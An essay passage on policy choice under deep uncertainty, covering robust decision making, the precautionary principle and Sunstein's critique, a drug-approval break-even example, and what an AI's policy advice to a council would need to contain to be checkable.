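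The mix of futures in the test set also affects a plan's success rate. A plan that works only in wet futures succeeds in 80% of a set with 800 wet futures and 200 dry ones, but in 20% if those numbers are reversed. Mogensen and Thorstad object that preferring a plan because it succeeds in more futures seems to treat the futures as equally likely, although the method was meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities.

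The best reply is to rely on the description of when a plan fails, which does not depend on how many dry futures the analysts included. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that analysts can also use the first results to add policies and change the set of futures, then repeat the analysis. In the climate study, a program searched for further futures that would contradict the conclusions and found none, but it used the same model, so it could not have found a danger missing from that model.

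Another worry is that analysts may call a policy "robust" merely because it is close to current policy. They might define a tolerable result as one no worse than today's, or keep only the proposals that nobody opposes. The Colorado study tested a package limited to measures that appeared in both of two rival plans. The package kept costs down but was less able to prevent shortages. Analysts can guard against this bias by testing existing policy in the same way as the alternatives. When they did this, existing management did badly in a dry Colorado basin, and doing nothing did consistently worse than a carbon tax in the climate study.

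### Precaution on both sides

People who cannot check an answer often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a weak form, says only that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, a strong form that a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with the activity.

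The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Delaying a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. Most often they neglect the wider effects of regulation, including the new dangers it can create. In many cases they also feel losses more keenly than missed gains, which favours the status quo because they notice the harm a new drug might do but overlook the patients it would save.

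A rule about the burden of proof gives good guidance only if waiting is the safer mistake, even though, as its defenders can answer, it does tell a regulator what to do until the evidence arrives. A break-even calculation can test whether waiting is safer by including the risks on both sides. Suppose that in its first year a safe drug would save 1,000 lives, while one with a hidden fault would cause 5,000 more deaths than it prevented, and that a year of further testing would reveal the fault. The earlier formula for weighing errors gives a threshold of 1,000/(1,000 + 5,000), so the regulator should wait only if the chance of a fault is above about 17%.

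### What an AI answer would have to contain

An AI system that replies "build the wall" gives a council nothing to use in any of these methods. A usable answer would contain:

- the options it compared, including doing nothing;
- a plausible range for each important input, the reasons for that range, and the value at which the recommendation would change;
- a description of the futures in which the recommended plan fails;
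- the measurements that would give early warning of those futures, with the level that should trigger a change of plan;
- the steps that the council could not reverse, and what a delay would cost.

For the city's wall, the central sentence of the answer might be "Build the low wall with stronger foundations, unless you think the chance of a fast rise is below 6% or above 81%." The council can check the arithmetic behind those limits, and an engineer with a flood model can check whether the wall fails under the conditions given in the answer. The AI's estimated range for the chance of a fast rise is harder to check. A range of 10% to 40% makes the choice look safe, and would do so even if the AI had left out good evidence for 90%. Councillors can ask for the evidence behind each end of the range. If the answer concerns a policy's effect, they can also ask how wide Manski's bounds would be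 without the added assumptions.

Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of this work. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) suggests that models such as GPT-4 could draft a table scoring climate policies against several criteria, for people to discuss and revise. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) is about having AI play the experts who help construct scenarios, and *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) is about using AI to help people build a planning model together. A simulated panel needs particular care, because experts played by one model are likely to share its mistakes and could all leave out the same possible future.

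Evidence that such tools improve long-term decisions will take decades to arrive. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that no such evidence exists even for robust decision making carried out by people, because too little time has passed to see the policies' results, and that studies of the method have instead examined how decision-makers use and perceive it. Researchers could run a narrower test now by giving an AI system the description of a water plan, asking when the plan would fail, and comparing its answer with the simulation's results.
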